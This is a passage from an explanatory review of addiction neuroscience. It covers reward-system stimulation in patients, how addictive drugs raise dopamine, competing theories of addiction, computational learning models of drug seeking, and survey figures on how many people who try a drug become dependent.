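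Thomas Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist in Bonn who has worked on this treatment, told Nautilus that he had never seen hypomania in these patients. When he set the current too high, the worst reaction was a tingling feeling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who treats depression by stimulating a different part of the brain, expects trouble from any electrode in the reward system and predicts "people who demand more and more current". Schlaepfer's patients have not behaved as she predicted, but this is only weak evidence against her prediction because a doctor controls the current and keeps it steady. It is also uncertain whether his electrodes reach the same fibres as Olds's did, because anatomists still disagree about how the human bundle corresponds to the rat's.

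### Pleasure or "wanting"?

Berridge doubts that Heath's and Delgado's electrodes produced pleasure, as both men believed. In 2008 he and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach used B-19 as evidence. According to Scientific American's summary, they argued that the current made B-19 want sex and press the button compulsively, but it did not bring him to orgasm by itself, and he never expressed any real contentment while pressing. On this view, pressing the button strengthened his urge instead of satisfying it.

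The narcolepsy patient's impatience fits this interpretation, and so does the behavior of the woman who begged for limits. Some evidence from drugs also supports it. Berridge notes that when amphetamine raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the size of the rise correlates well with how much people say they want more of the drug, but poorly with how much they say they like it.

However, B-19 did report pleasure. Kringelbach and Berridge have to discount those reports, which is reasonable given Heath's weak methods, but those methods also make the absence of any recorded contentment hard to interpret. The German man's case is harder to discount because he rated his well-being at 10 and smiled while a doctor was changing the voltage, so his happiness did not have to be inferred from how hard he worked for the stimulation. His electrodes were in a different place from B-19's, and he may have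 felt better partly because his anxiety had gone, but his case still suggests that stimulating a reward region can make a person feel very happy.

Stimulation probably produces a mix of "wanting", pleasure and relief that varies with the electrode's position and the strength of the current. To tell these effects apart, Heath would have had to ask his patients how they felt before, during and after each burst, without letting them know which site was active or whether the current was on.

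### How far a few patients can take the argument

All these patients were ill before they received stimulation, and some of them gained relief from it. A healthy person would not have pain, narcolepsy or severe anxiety to escape. Illness may also have left the patients with less to give up by pressing the button, since someone in constant pain has fewer other pleasures.

Doctors tend to publish striking cases. Only a handful of reports describe compulsive use, although more than 35,000 people had received electrodes for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders by around 2010. But few of those patients had electrodes aimed at reward regions, and most could not turn up their own current, so we can infer little from the total about how many people would behave like Portenoy's patient if they had her stimulator.

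These patients agreed to an operation to treat an illness, not to seek reward for its own sake, and the ones who wanted more current asked for it after they had felt its effects.

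## How do drugs act on the reward system, and is "hijacking" the right word?

An electrode stimulates a small area around its tip, whereas a drug travels through the blood to the whole brain and acts wherever there are molecules it can bind to. This is why alcohol makes people clumsy as well as cheerful. But according to *The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs*, all addictive drugs raise dopamine in the regions that receive fibres from the mesolimbic dopamine system.

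### How each drug raises dopamine

A neuron releases dopamine into the narrow gap between itself and the next cell, and a protein called a transporter then pumps it back. Cocaine blocks the transporter, so the dopamine stays in the gap longer. Amphetamine makes the transporter run backwards, so dopamine leaks out even when the neuron is not firing. Nicotine excites the dopamine neurons directly. Opioids such as heroin and morphine quieten other neurons in the midbrain that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons, so the dopamine neurons fire more. Alcohol acts on several kinds of receptor at once and, among other effects, causes brief surges of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

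A drug, like the current from an electrode, can keep raising dopamine no matter how familiar it becomes. The next section describes models of learning built on this idea.

The speed of the rise also matters. Smoke carries nicotine to the brain within seconds, while a patch releases it over hours, and smokers crave cigarettes far more than patches. A fast rise is more like the burst of activity in dopamine neurons after a surprise, and it comes soon after the action that caused it. The pattern of use matters too. Rats that take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them get repeated spikes of the drug in the brain, and they later show more addiction-like behaviour than rats that can take it continuously for six hours or more a day.

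None of this explains why some people find it so hard to stop. Researchers have proposed four main answers, which are not mutually exclusive.

### Sensitized "wanting"

Repeated use weakens some of a drug's effects, which is called tolerance, but researchers found in the 1980s that it strengthens others, which is called sensitization. A rat given amphetamine on and off becomes more active with each dose, and its brain releases more dopamine. Sensitization can last for months or years after the last dose. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge combined it with Berridge's finding that dopamine drives "wanting" rather than "liking" to form a theory of addiction. Their 2024 paper, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, reviews the evidence since. They think repeated use leaves the dopamine systems of vulnerable people over-responsive to the drug and its cues, so these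 people "want" the drug more without necessarily liking it more.

The most direct human evidence comes from a ten-year study of drinkers. Those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, but their liking for it stayed high and stable. In an experiment on rats, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, when each rat encountered a rod that gave it mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but the stimulated rats kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

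The main difficulty for the sensitization theory is that it predicts a stronger dopamine response in addicted people, but some brain scans show a weaker one. Robinson and Berridge reply that sensitization may not appear in a laboratory because people don't usually take drugs there. Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel little craving until a long flight is nearly over. Cocaine users had a sensitized dopamine response in a scanner when they could prepare the drug with their own equipment, but not in a study without the equipment. Tolerance may also hide sensitization for the first few weeks after someone stops taking a drug. Both replies have supporting evidence, but together they can explain almost any result after the fact. A fair test would fix the setting and the length of abstinence in advance.

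### Relief from withdrawal

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain counters every strong feeling with an opposite one. A drug causes pleasure, which they called the a-process, and this sets off a slower, unpleasant b-process. The person feels the difference between the two. Suppose the first dose produces 10 units of pleasure and 2 of the opposing feeling. The person feels 8 units better, then 2 units worse than normal once the drug has worn off. With repeated use, the a-process stays at 10 but the b-process grows to 7. The same dose now makes the person feel only 3 units better, then 7 units worse than normal. The theory accounts for both tolerance, the weaker high, and withdrawal, the deeper low.

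George Koob and Michel Le Moal later added that the b-process may not fade fully before the next dose, so the person's normal mood gradually sinks. They call this allostasis, and Koob attributes much of the distress to the stress messenger corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). Rats that can take cocaine for many hours a day do take more over time, and some evidence suggests they also need stronger brain stimulation to find it rewarding.

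But many people go through withdrawal, recover, and start using again months later. Cocaine causes only mild withdrawal, and one 28-day study of users found no lasting disturbance of mood. The evidence on CRF is also mixed, because food releases it in the amygdala too and rats will seek out stimulation of CRF neurons. Taking larger doses doesn't prove that the pleasure has faded either, since a user may have become tolerant to the drug's unpleasant effects. Relief from distress probably explains continued use better than it explains relapse long afterwards, and it fits alcohol and opioids better than cocaine.

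### Habit

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, of the University of Cambridge, argue that drug users at first seek the drug deliberately for its effects, and later seek it out of habit. In learning theory terms, behaviour shifts from model-based control, in which a person predicts the outcome of each option, to model-free control, in which stored values from past rewards guide the choice. Control also moves from the lower part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, to the upper and outer part during this shift. Experimenters test whether a rat is acting from habit by making the reward worthless and seeing whether the rat keeps working for it.

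In people addicted to alcohol, researchers have found less activity than usual in regions that support goal-directed choice and more in a region that supports habits. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether the addiction or the difference in brain activity came first.

Everyday habits, however, usually take over when someone is not paying attention. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple helped him avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Guthrie had lit the cigarette automatically after finishing his apple, but had felt no compulsion. People with addictions also have to find money and a seller, often in changing and risky circumstances, which takes a lot of planning. Everitt and Robbins have since suggested that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality, and that a habit becomes compulsive only when people also lose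 some control over their behaviour. Robinson and Berridge object that "Must Do!" sounds like motivation, in which case habit no longer explains most of the behaviour.

### Weakened control

Rita Goldstein and Nora Volkow put more emphasis on the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead that helps people plan and restrain themselves. They call the problem impaired response inhibition and salience attribution, a term *Digital Addiction and Sleep* also uses. It means that drugs come to seem more important than everything else, and the person becomes worse at holding back. Brain scans partly support this. People who have used drugs for longer tend to have less grey matter in the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal region that helps them weigh up their options.

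Drugs may not have caused all of the weakness, though. One study found the same deficit in another frontal region in both stimulant users and their siblings who did not take drugs. Poor control also doesn't explain where the urge comes from.

Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, propose a narrower fault. Obstacles such as a rising price or a missing dealer usually frustrate people until they give up, but they suggest that this no longer happens in some addicted people. They admit that no one has tested the idea directly in people.

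### When the drug is a medicine for Parkinson's disease

Street drugs have many effects besides raising dopamine, and researchers usually study users only after years of use. Dopamine's role is easier to see in Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Doctors treat the disease with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with the dopamine agonists described earlier. Untreated patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions.

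*Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues, 2026) reports that compulsive behaviours such as gambling, shopping or binge eating affect 14% of patients on dopamine agonists, 7.2% of those on levodopa and 17.7% of those on both. The figure rises to 30–40% when researchers include compulsive hobbies. A smaller group, about 3–5%, compulsively take the medicine itself, and some of them visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Levodopa releases more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of these compulsive users than in other patients, and the size of the release correlates with how much they want the medicine, not how much they like it.

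Agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors fairly steadily, are more likely to set off gambling or shopping. But patients who overuse their medicine usually want short-acting kinds such as levodopa, which can produce sharp peaks in stimulation with each dose. They may prefer these partly because they can easily connect a sudden change in mood with the tablet that caused it.

Only one study has followed patients with medication-related mood swings from before these compulsions developed, and it found that they were at higher risk of both problems. Euphoria while the medicine was working predicted these problems better than low mood between doses. This is evidence against relief from withdrawal as the main cause, but it also suggests that pleasure may matter more at the start than Robinson and Berridge's theory implies.

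Dopamine treatment alone is not enough to cause these compulsions, since most patients never develop them. Those who do tended to be more drawn to novelty and less sensitive to punishment beforehand. Parkinson's itself also seems to contribute, since people who take dopamine agonists for restless legs can develop the same compulsions but do so less often.

### Mice that stimulated their own dopamine neurons

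At Christian Lüscher's laboratory at the University of Geneva, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) studied dopamine stimulation without any drug in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*. Genetically engineered mice could press a lever to excite their own dopamine neurons with laser light, and all of them learned to do it. Weeks after the experimenters removed the laser, a cue that had accompanied the light made the mice seek the light again. When the light also came with a mild electric shock to the feet, some mice stopped pressing and others carried on.

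Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) describes how the laboratory repeated the test with 109 mice. The mice could stimulate themselves for 40 minutes a day over almost two weeks. The experimenters then added a shock on a random third of occasions. About 60% of the mice kept stimulating themselves, and 40% largely stopped.

Before the shocks began, the two groups had stimulated themselves about equally often and had been willing to work about equally hard for the light. The mice that persevered did not have a larger share of light-sensitive neurons. When the experimenters retested some of the mice over the following two months, each mouse behaved much as it had the first time. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* found the same split in other mice, but its results suggest that a mouse's earlier history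 of self-stimulation may affect whether it perseveres.

The mice that persevered had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum. When the experimenters weakened these connections, the mice became less willing to risk a shock. When they strengthened the same connections in mice that had given up, those mice went back to pressing. Each change lasted six days. The connections therefore helped to cause the persistence. This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of weak frontal control, because the mice that kept pressing had a stronger signal from the frontal cortex.

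All the mice were genetically identical, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), so inherited differences cannot explain the split. Lüscher's group suggested that each mouse's experiences might have changed how its genes worked, but had not yet tested this.

In studies of cocaine, only about 20% of rats keep taking the drug despite shocks, even after about 100 days of use. Laser stimulation of dopamine neurons may therefore be harder to resist than cocaine, though the animals and procedures differ too much for a firm comparison. The laser also switches these neurons on and off far faster than any drug does.

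Persistence may not be a fixed trait either. In *Alcohol Cues Invigorate Aversion‐Resistant Alcohol Drinking*, Bauer and Richard (2026) gave ten rats alcohol made bitter with quinine. The rats put up with more bitterness when a sound announced the alcohol than when they drank in their home cages, and a rat's persistence in one setting did not predict its persistence in the other. Lüscher's mice were consistent from one test to the next, but the experimenters always tested them the same way.

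### Do opioids need dopamine?

Heroin may be rewarding even without dopamine. Rats keep taking it after researchers have destroyed dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens or blocked dopamine receptors there, and mice that lack dopamine still prefer a place where they have received morphine. In a study of people with heroin addiction, an injection of 50 mg of heroin produced euphoria but no measurable rise in dopamine. David Nutt and colleagues concluded that dopamine plays a smaller part in opioid addiction, if any. Aldo Badiani and colleagues add that both people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine elsewhere, and argue that the two drugs are rewarding in fundamentally different ways.

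Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, respond that the brain scans are easy to misread. The scans use a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so less tracer binds when dopamine rises. In earlier work, a fivefold rise in dopamine reduced binding by only 10%. Morphine reduced binding by 8–9% in people who had used opioids before but were not dependent on them. Critics call this change very small, but it could reflect nearly a fivefold rise in dopamine.

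The people in the scans that found no rise had also used heroin for about a decade and were taking methadone, an opioid that doctors prescribe in its place. They were scanned 24 hours after their last dose, when tolerance might have hidden any sensitization. But this can't explain every negative result. In people who did not use drugs, another opioid, alfentanil, changed binding in the opposite direction, which may mean dopamine fell.

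Robinson and Berridge concede that nobody has shown that heroin itself raises dopamine in people. The animal evidence is stronger. In mice, heroin activates a particular group of dopamine neurons, and the mice stop taking the drug when researchers inhibit dopamine neurons. These findings are hard to reconcile with the older studies of rats, and it is unclear which results better predict what happens in people.

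Part of the disagreement is about what dopamine is supposed to explain. Berridge doesn't think pleasure depends on dopamine, so a heroin high without a rise in dopamine is consistent with his view. But his theory does require that opioid cues make addicted people "want" the drug by acting on systems in which dopamine matters. Many scans show that these cues activate the nucleus accumbens and related regions in opioid users, but those scans measure blood oxygen, not dopamine. In one of the studies of methadone patients, researchers detected no dopamine release when the patients expected heroin. The theory may well apply to opioids, but the evidence in people is much weaker than it is for cocaine.

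### What "hijacking" gets right and what it hides

Fleury and colleagues write that repeated drug use "hijacks" the mesolimbic dopamine system, and many other researchers use the same word. The word describes one part of the process well. Drugs act on the system that animals use to learn about food and mates, and a needle or a bar then takes on new importance. The word also suits people who relapse after sincerely deciding to stop, because they end up in a situation they didn't want.

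But "hijacking" suggests that a drug takes control of anyone who uses it, and drugs don't affect everyone the same way. Forty per cent of Lüscher's mice gave up the laser once it came with pain, although it acted directly on their dopamine neurons. Most Parkinson's patients take dopamine medicines for years without developing a gambling problem. The drug alone can't explain these differences.

"Hijacking" also implies that people with addictions have lost control of their actions. Robinson and Berridge reject this, even though they believe that addictive urges can be extraordinarily strong. People with addictions sometimes resist, respond to rewards and threats, and choose when to use drugs. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to starvation. A starving person still chooses to eat, but hunger makes any other choice very hard, and someone who can resist once or twice may not manage it a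 hundred times. A later section covers whether addiction is a disease.

The metaphor also leaves out people's reasons for using drugs. They may want to fit in, enjoy themselves or feel less anxious. Robinson and Berridge think such reasons may fully explain why many people use drugs. Someone who drinks to get through a party and then feels less nervous has got what they wanted, even if drinking is a poor long-term solution. The word "hijacked" better fits a Parkinson's patient who starts to gamble, because he took his tablets to help him move.

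## Can addiction be modelled as learning from a corrupted reward signal?

One version of the idea loosely called "hijacking" is precise enough to write as an equation. If dopamine carries the reward prediction error, and a drug raises dopamine at every dose, the brain would keep learning that the drug was better than expected, however often the person had taken it. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish worked out how a learner with this fault would behave.

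### The ordinary rule

Redish started from temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The program stores a value for each situation, which is its estimate of the reward still to come. Each time it moves to a new situation, it corrects the value of the one it has just left:

*error = discount × (reward + value of new situation) − value of old situation*

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes delayed rewards count for less. As in the simpler rule in the first section, the program adds the learning rate times the error to the old value. But here the error includes the value of the new situation, so the program can learn from reaching a promising situation before any reward arrives.

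Suppose a tone always comes just before a sip of juice worth 1, and ignore the discount. At first the juice is unexpected, and the resulting error raises the value of the tone. Once that value reaches 1, the juice no longer causes an error. But the tone still comes without warning, so the error now occurs when the tone starts. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues had found the same shift in dopamine neurons, which first fired at an unexpected reward and later at the cue that predicted it.

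### Adding a drug

Redish changed the error for the moment when a drug arrives:

*error = the larger of (usual error + D) and D*

D is the extra dopamine that the drug releases through its chemical action. It adds to the usual error, and the total can never fall below D. Learning raises the expectation, which can cancel the usual error but not D.

If a drug is worth 1 as an ordinary reward, D is 0.2, the learning rate is 0.1 and nothing of value follows, the first dose gives an error of 1.2 and raises the drug's learned value from 0 to 0.12. The second gives an error of 1.08 and raises the value to 0.228. After about 17 doses the value reaches 1 and the ordinary part of the error has fallen to zero. From then on the error stays at its floor of 0.2, so every dose adds another 0.02.

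| Trials | Ordinary reward of 1 | D added, no floor | D added, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| 67 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.66 |

Around trial 67, the drug's learned value overtakes that of a rival reward worth 2, although the drug would be worth only 1 as an ordinary reward. Its value keeps growing only because the model assumes a floor on the error, so that some error remains after any amount of learning. Without that floor, the drug would behave like a reward worth 1.2 and never catch up.

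Redish's simulated agents chose each option in proportion to its value, so they did not take the drug every time, even after its value overtook a rival's. A large enough alternative could still compete. He used a much smaller D, 0.025 compared with an ordinary reward of 1, and the agents' preference for the drug still grew over hundreds of choices. In these simulations, the ordinary reward explains the drug's early appeal and D explains the gradual shift to compulsion, without sensitization or withdrawal.

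He thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without limit, since the brain compensates for repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the agents behaved much as before.

### Does the brain go on learning about a drug it expects?

Redish's model predicts that experienced users become less sensitive to price, because a fixed cost matters less as the drug's value grows. In his simulations, rising cost reduced drug use about half as steeply as it reduced use of an ordinary reward. The model also predicts that dopamine surges twice in an experienced animal, once at the cue and again when the animal receives the drug. Researchers had already seen both surges in rats trained with cocaine, and later work found them in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. But the second surge is a weak test of the model, because it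 is expected simply from the fact that cocaine raises dopamine directly.

Blocking is a better test. When a light already predicts food, a rat normally fails to learn about a sound added to the light. If a drug replaces the food, the floor should keep the error positive, so the rat should keep learning about the sound. In the worked case, the sound would gain 0.02 at every pairing even though the light fully predicted the drug.

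Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, ran this test with cocaine and found blocking, contrary to the model's prediction. The result could still fit the model if D is small, because the second cue would then gain value slowly and a short experiment could miss it. But a second experiment also went against the model. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Under Redish's rule, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, because even a small dose produces a positive error. Instead, the rats pressed less for the smaller dose, as if it were less than they had expected.

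In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), Redish accepts that these results don't fit his model, but suggests that the model may apply only to the minority of animals that become addicted. His best evidence is a 2014 nicotine experiment by Jaffe and colleagues. Most of their rats showed normal blocking, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. The same rats showed normal blocking with food, so they didn't simply learn differently from the others.

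This is a reasonable defence, since most people and animals that take drugs do not become addicted. It also makes the model harder to refute, because a failed test can always be attributed to using rats that were not addicted. Researchers could avoid this by first finding the animals that will endure an electric shock to get cocaine and then testing them for blocking. According to Redish, nobody had done so by 2021.

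The mechanism can work when dopamine comes in a short burst. In Millard and colleagues' experiment, stimulating dopamine neurons overcame blocking. Cocaine may fail to do the same because it raises dopamine over minutes, so the extra dopamine doesn't mark any one event as better than expected.

### Recording the neurons

If a drug's cue gains value without limit, dopamine neurons should respond more to that cue than to a cue for food or water. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by recording the same neurons' responses to both kinds of cue. The drug was remifentanil, an opioid that wears off within minutes.

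In the first experiment, seven rats heard one tone before a drop of sugar water, another as a pump began to infuse remifentanil, and a third that predicted nothing. The rats would work harder for the drug than for the sugar water. Yet the responses of 21 dopamine neurons to the two reward cues did not differ significantly.

Opioids had still changed the neurons. They fired more at rest than neurons in four rats that had never received the drug, and they responded more strongly to the sugar cue, the sugar itself and even the tone that predicted nothing. When the experimenters withheld the sugar, firing dipped about as much in both groups, so the opioid-exposed neurons could still signal that an expected reward was missing.

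The second experiment compared a cue for water with a cue for the same amount of water plus remifentanil. The experimenters recorded on days without the drug, so that it could not affect the neurons directly. Rats that had taken the drug hurried to the drug's water port when they heard its cue. Their neurons responded slightly more to that cue than to the water cue, but so did the neurons of rats that had received only salt water in place of the drug. The neurons of rats with a history of opioids again responded more strongly to both cues. One rat with this history showed no special interest in the drug cue, and its neurons behaved more like those of rats that had never had opioids.

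Lehmann and colleagues conclude that opioids strengthen an animal's response to every cue in the place where it takes the drug. They compare this to Parkinson's patients with medication-related compulsions, whose brains release more dopamine in response to cues for ordinary rewards than other patients' brains do. However, a general increase doesn't explain why the rats in the second experiment were especially drawn to the drug cue. Some other part of the brain would have to distinguish that cue from the others.

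These results count against the idea that a drug's cue always gains a uniquely large dopamine response, at least for opioids. They are less decisive for cocaine, the drug Redish mainly had in mind. Cocaine acts where dopamine neurons release dopamine, so recordings of their firing could miss part of its effect. Remifentanil also raised firing slowly, over tens of seconds, whereas the surge in the equation occurs at a definite moment. The experimenters did not select rats that would take the drug despite punishment, so the results do not rule out Redish's defence about the addicted minority.

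### Knowing better and doing it anyway

With Redish's floor, the error is at least D even if a severe shock arrives with the drug and counts as part of the same outcome, so the drug's value still rises. This does not fit the mice in Lüscher's laboratory that gave up the laser because of the shocks. A model with a single stored value also cannot describe a person who sincerely judges that a drug is bad for them and takes it anyway.

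Keramati and Gutkin's *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) addresses both problems with a learner that has several levels of value. The top level evaluates a whole plan, such as getting a drink, and the lowest evaluates individual movements. The levels correspond to loops between the cortex and the striatum, which dopamine pathways connect in a chain from the lower striatum to the upper. Each level learns partly from the value one level above it, which normally speeds up learning because the more abstract levels have less to work out.

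A drug adds D at each step down the chain. Keramati and Gutkin leave out the floor, so each level settles at a finite value, D higher than the level above. In their simulation, an ordinary reward is worth 10 at every level and a later punishment subtracts 16. Suppose there are four levels, the drug's value at the most abstract level is also 10, and D is 4. From the most abstract level down, the values settle at 10, 14, 18 and 22 before the punishment and at −6, −2, 2 and 6 afterwards. The person's considered judgement is now against the drug, but the drug's value is still positive at the levels that control movement.

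The level with the most certain estimates controls behaviour. The abstract levels learn quickly and control behaviour at first, but the detailed levels become more precise with practice and gradually take over. The model also accounts for normal blocking with drugs, because the learner's expectations can catch up with the drug when there is no floor on the prediction error.

Some evidence from rats fits the chain. Over three weeks of cocaine use, a cue for the drug began to trigger dopamine release in the lower striatum almost at once, but in the upper and outer striatum only after long experience. The later response did not develop when researchers had damaged the lower striatum on the same side of the brain. Keramati and Gutkin's simulations reproduce this order, but they built the model partly to explain it. The model is less convincing about the planning needed to get drugs, because that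 planning happens at the levels that, in the model, learn to avoid the drug.

### Learning to keep a drug at a certain level

Rats that can press a lever for cocaine freely usually space out their doses, and they press more often if the experimenter halves each dose. A learning model in which the drug's value only grows doesn't explain this pattern. In an older model, the rat presses when the cocaine in its body falls below a target level, known as a set point.

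For example, suppose the rat keeps about 10 units of the drug in its body and clears a tenth of it each minute. It loses one unit a minute, so a two-unit dose every two minutes keeps the level roughly steady. If each dose contains only one unit, the rat has to press every minute.

The thermostat model does not explain how a rat learns to press, or why rats with many hours of access a day take more over time. *Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) combines a set point with reward learning to explain both. In its model, a dose is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its target, and heavy use raises the target. If the target in the example rose from 10 units to 20, the rat would lose two units a minute instead of one and need twice as much cocaine to stay at the target.

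This explains the result that Redish's rule predicted incorrectly, because a smaller dose moves the rat less far towards its target and so should lose value. The model also reproduces escalating use and the way a single dose can restart drug seeking. Keramati and colleagues tested some of its new predictions on rats, and the results matched. Relapse after months without the drug is harder to explain, because the target that the drug raised would have to stay raised all that time.

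The theory also implies that a person whose needs have changed in this way could plan as well as anyone else, but with the aim of getting the drug.

### Do heavy drinkers plan less?

The habit theory from the previous section implies that addicted people rely less on model-based control, which predicts outcomes, and more on stored values. Researchers usually test this with a game called the two-step task. In one version, a player chooses between two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and the player can win or lose points on either planet.

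A player's strategy shows in the choice made after a ship flies to the planet it rarely visits and the player wins. A player who relies on stored values picks the same ship again because it has just led to a win, while one who plans picks the other ship because it usually flies to the planet with the points. From many such choices, researchers estimate a weight between 0 (purely model-free, using stored values) and 1 (purely model-based, using planning).

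*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues, 2025) gave the task to 67 people with alcohol use disorder, which was mild in 21, moderate in 29 and severe in 17. Severity made no detectable difference. The severe group's weight was 0.04 higher than the mild group's (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.18). This interval rules out a large drop in planning but not a modest one. The study also excluded people who wanted to give up alcohol altogether or needed medical help to withdraw, so the most severe cases may be missing.

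For up to a year, the participants recorded their drinking on a smartphone and reported every eight days whether they intended to cut down. When they intended to, those who had planned more in the game cut down more. The study can't show that planning caused the larger reductions, but it suggests that planning has more to do with carrying out a decision to drink less than with how severe the disorder is.

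A person might also be able to plan but fail to do so when the stakes are high. Ramakrishnan, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users*, multiplied the points by five on some trials. The 34 people who rarely or never drank relied more on planning in those trials, but the 47 who drank more often did not. Drinking in the second group ranged from several times a month to more than once a day, so the result is only weak evidence about addiction. That group also included 12 people over 40, while the other had none, although age did not correlate with the measures of planning.

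The usual two-step task may be the wrong place to look, because it has nothing to do with alcohol and treats every choice as a mixture of only two methods, habit and planning. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, looked for a third method between the two. This method, the successor representation, stores how often each later situation tends to follow the present one. Someone leaving work might store that they usually end up at home and sometimes at a bar. If the bar starts serving better drinks, they can adjust at once, but if the subway line to the bar changes, they are slow to work out the consequences. Researchers using the two-step task would mistake this partial habit for planning.

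The researchers recruited 260 high-risk and 260 low-risk drinkers online and had them learn routes through either a virtual bar or a virtual apartment. They then changed the rewards or the routes partway along and checked whether people made different choices at the start of the route. High-risk drinkers did not use the successor representation more than low-risk drinkers did. In the bar, however, both groups seemed to rely less on this kind of flexible method and more on stored values.

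Alcohol-related places may make people behave more habitually, but the kind of reward could also explain the result, because the players in the bar collected pictures of their favourite drinks while the others collected cash. The low-risk drinkers changed too, so the effect can't be what separates them from people with a drinking problem.

None of these studies supports a general shift from planning to habit in people who drink heavily. This counts against the habit theory much more than against Redish's original model, in which a drug inflates only its own value and does not affect learning about other rewards.

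### What a stored value leaves out

The models explain how a drug could become harder to resist without becoming more pleasant. In temporal-difference learning, value guides choice and doesn't measure pleasure, so Redish compares it to Berridge's "wanting". Keramati and Gutkin add a reason someone might act on that value while disagreeing with it.

Relapse is harder to model. Under the ordinary learning rule, a cue loses its value when no reward follows. With the learning rate from the worked case, a drug cue worth 2 would fall below 0.2 after 22 encounters without the drug, so a drinker could lose a craving by walking past the bar for a month without drinking. Redish acknowledges that simple decay is a poor model of what happens when a reward stops, since animals can quickly recover a response that seemed to have gone. The brain may keep the old association and learn separately that it doesn't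 currently apply.

A value learned in the past also can't explain why the same cue is more tempting on some days than others. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) model "wanting" as depending on both earlier learning and the state of the brain when the cue appears. A change in that state could then make a cue more tempting immediately, without any new experience of the drug.

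*Rethinking computational models of addiction* objects that models of this kind fit too neatly with the view of addiction as a brain disease and neglect its psychological and social causes. Redish's later work partly answers this objection. He now thinks that many different faults can lead to the same behaviour, and that treatment should depend on which fault a person has. He gives the example of a teenager who smokes because he wrongly believes it will make him attractive to girls. Nothing needs to be wrong with the boy's dopamine, because he is planning with a false belief.

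## How many people who try a drug become addicted, and how many stop?

Redish defended his model by suggesting that it applies only to the minority of users who become addicted. To find out how large that minority is, researchers have surveyed the general population about which drugs people have taken and what happened next. Most of these surveys used an older diagnosis, dependence, which roughly matches moderate to severe substance use disorder.

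In *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (1994), Anthony, Warner and Kessler reported on interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. They counted people as dependent if they had ever had at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal or failed attempts to cut down, for a month or repeatedly over a longer time. Taking a drug once counted as use, but taking a medicine as prescribed did not. In *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2010), Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues estimated how the risk of dependence builds up in the years after first use. They used a larger national survey from the early 2000s, with 2,259 cocaine users and 28,907 drinkers. Drug Policy Facts quotes their figures for the first ten years.

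| Drug | Users ever dependent (Anthony and colleagues) | Dependent within ten years of first use (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) | Dependent at some time in life (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 23.1% | – | – |
| Cocaine | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Other stimulants | 11.2% | – | – |
| Sedatives and anti-anxiety drugs | 9.2% | – | – |
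| Cannabis | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Painkillers | 7.5% | – | – |
| Psychedelics | 4.9% | – | – |
| Inhalants | 3.7% | – | – |

Except for tobacco, every drug in the table led to dependence in less than a quarter of the people who tried it. The heroin figure is the least certain, with a margin of error from roughly 12% to 34%, because only 1.5% of the population had used heroin. It also depends on who counts as a user. An earlier American survey considered only people who had taken heroin more than five times, and 44% of them had at some point been dependent on it or abused it.

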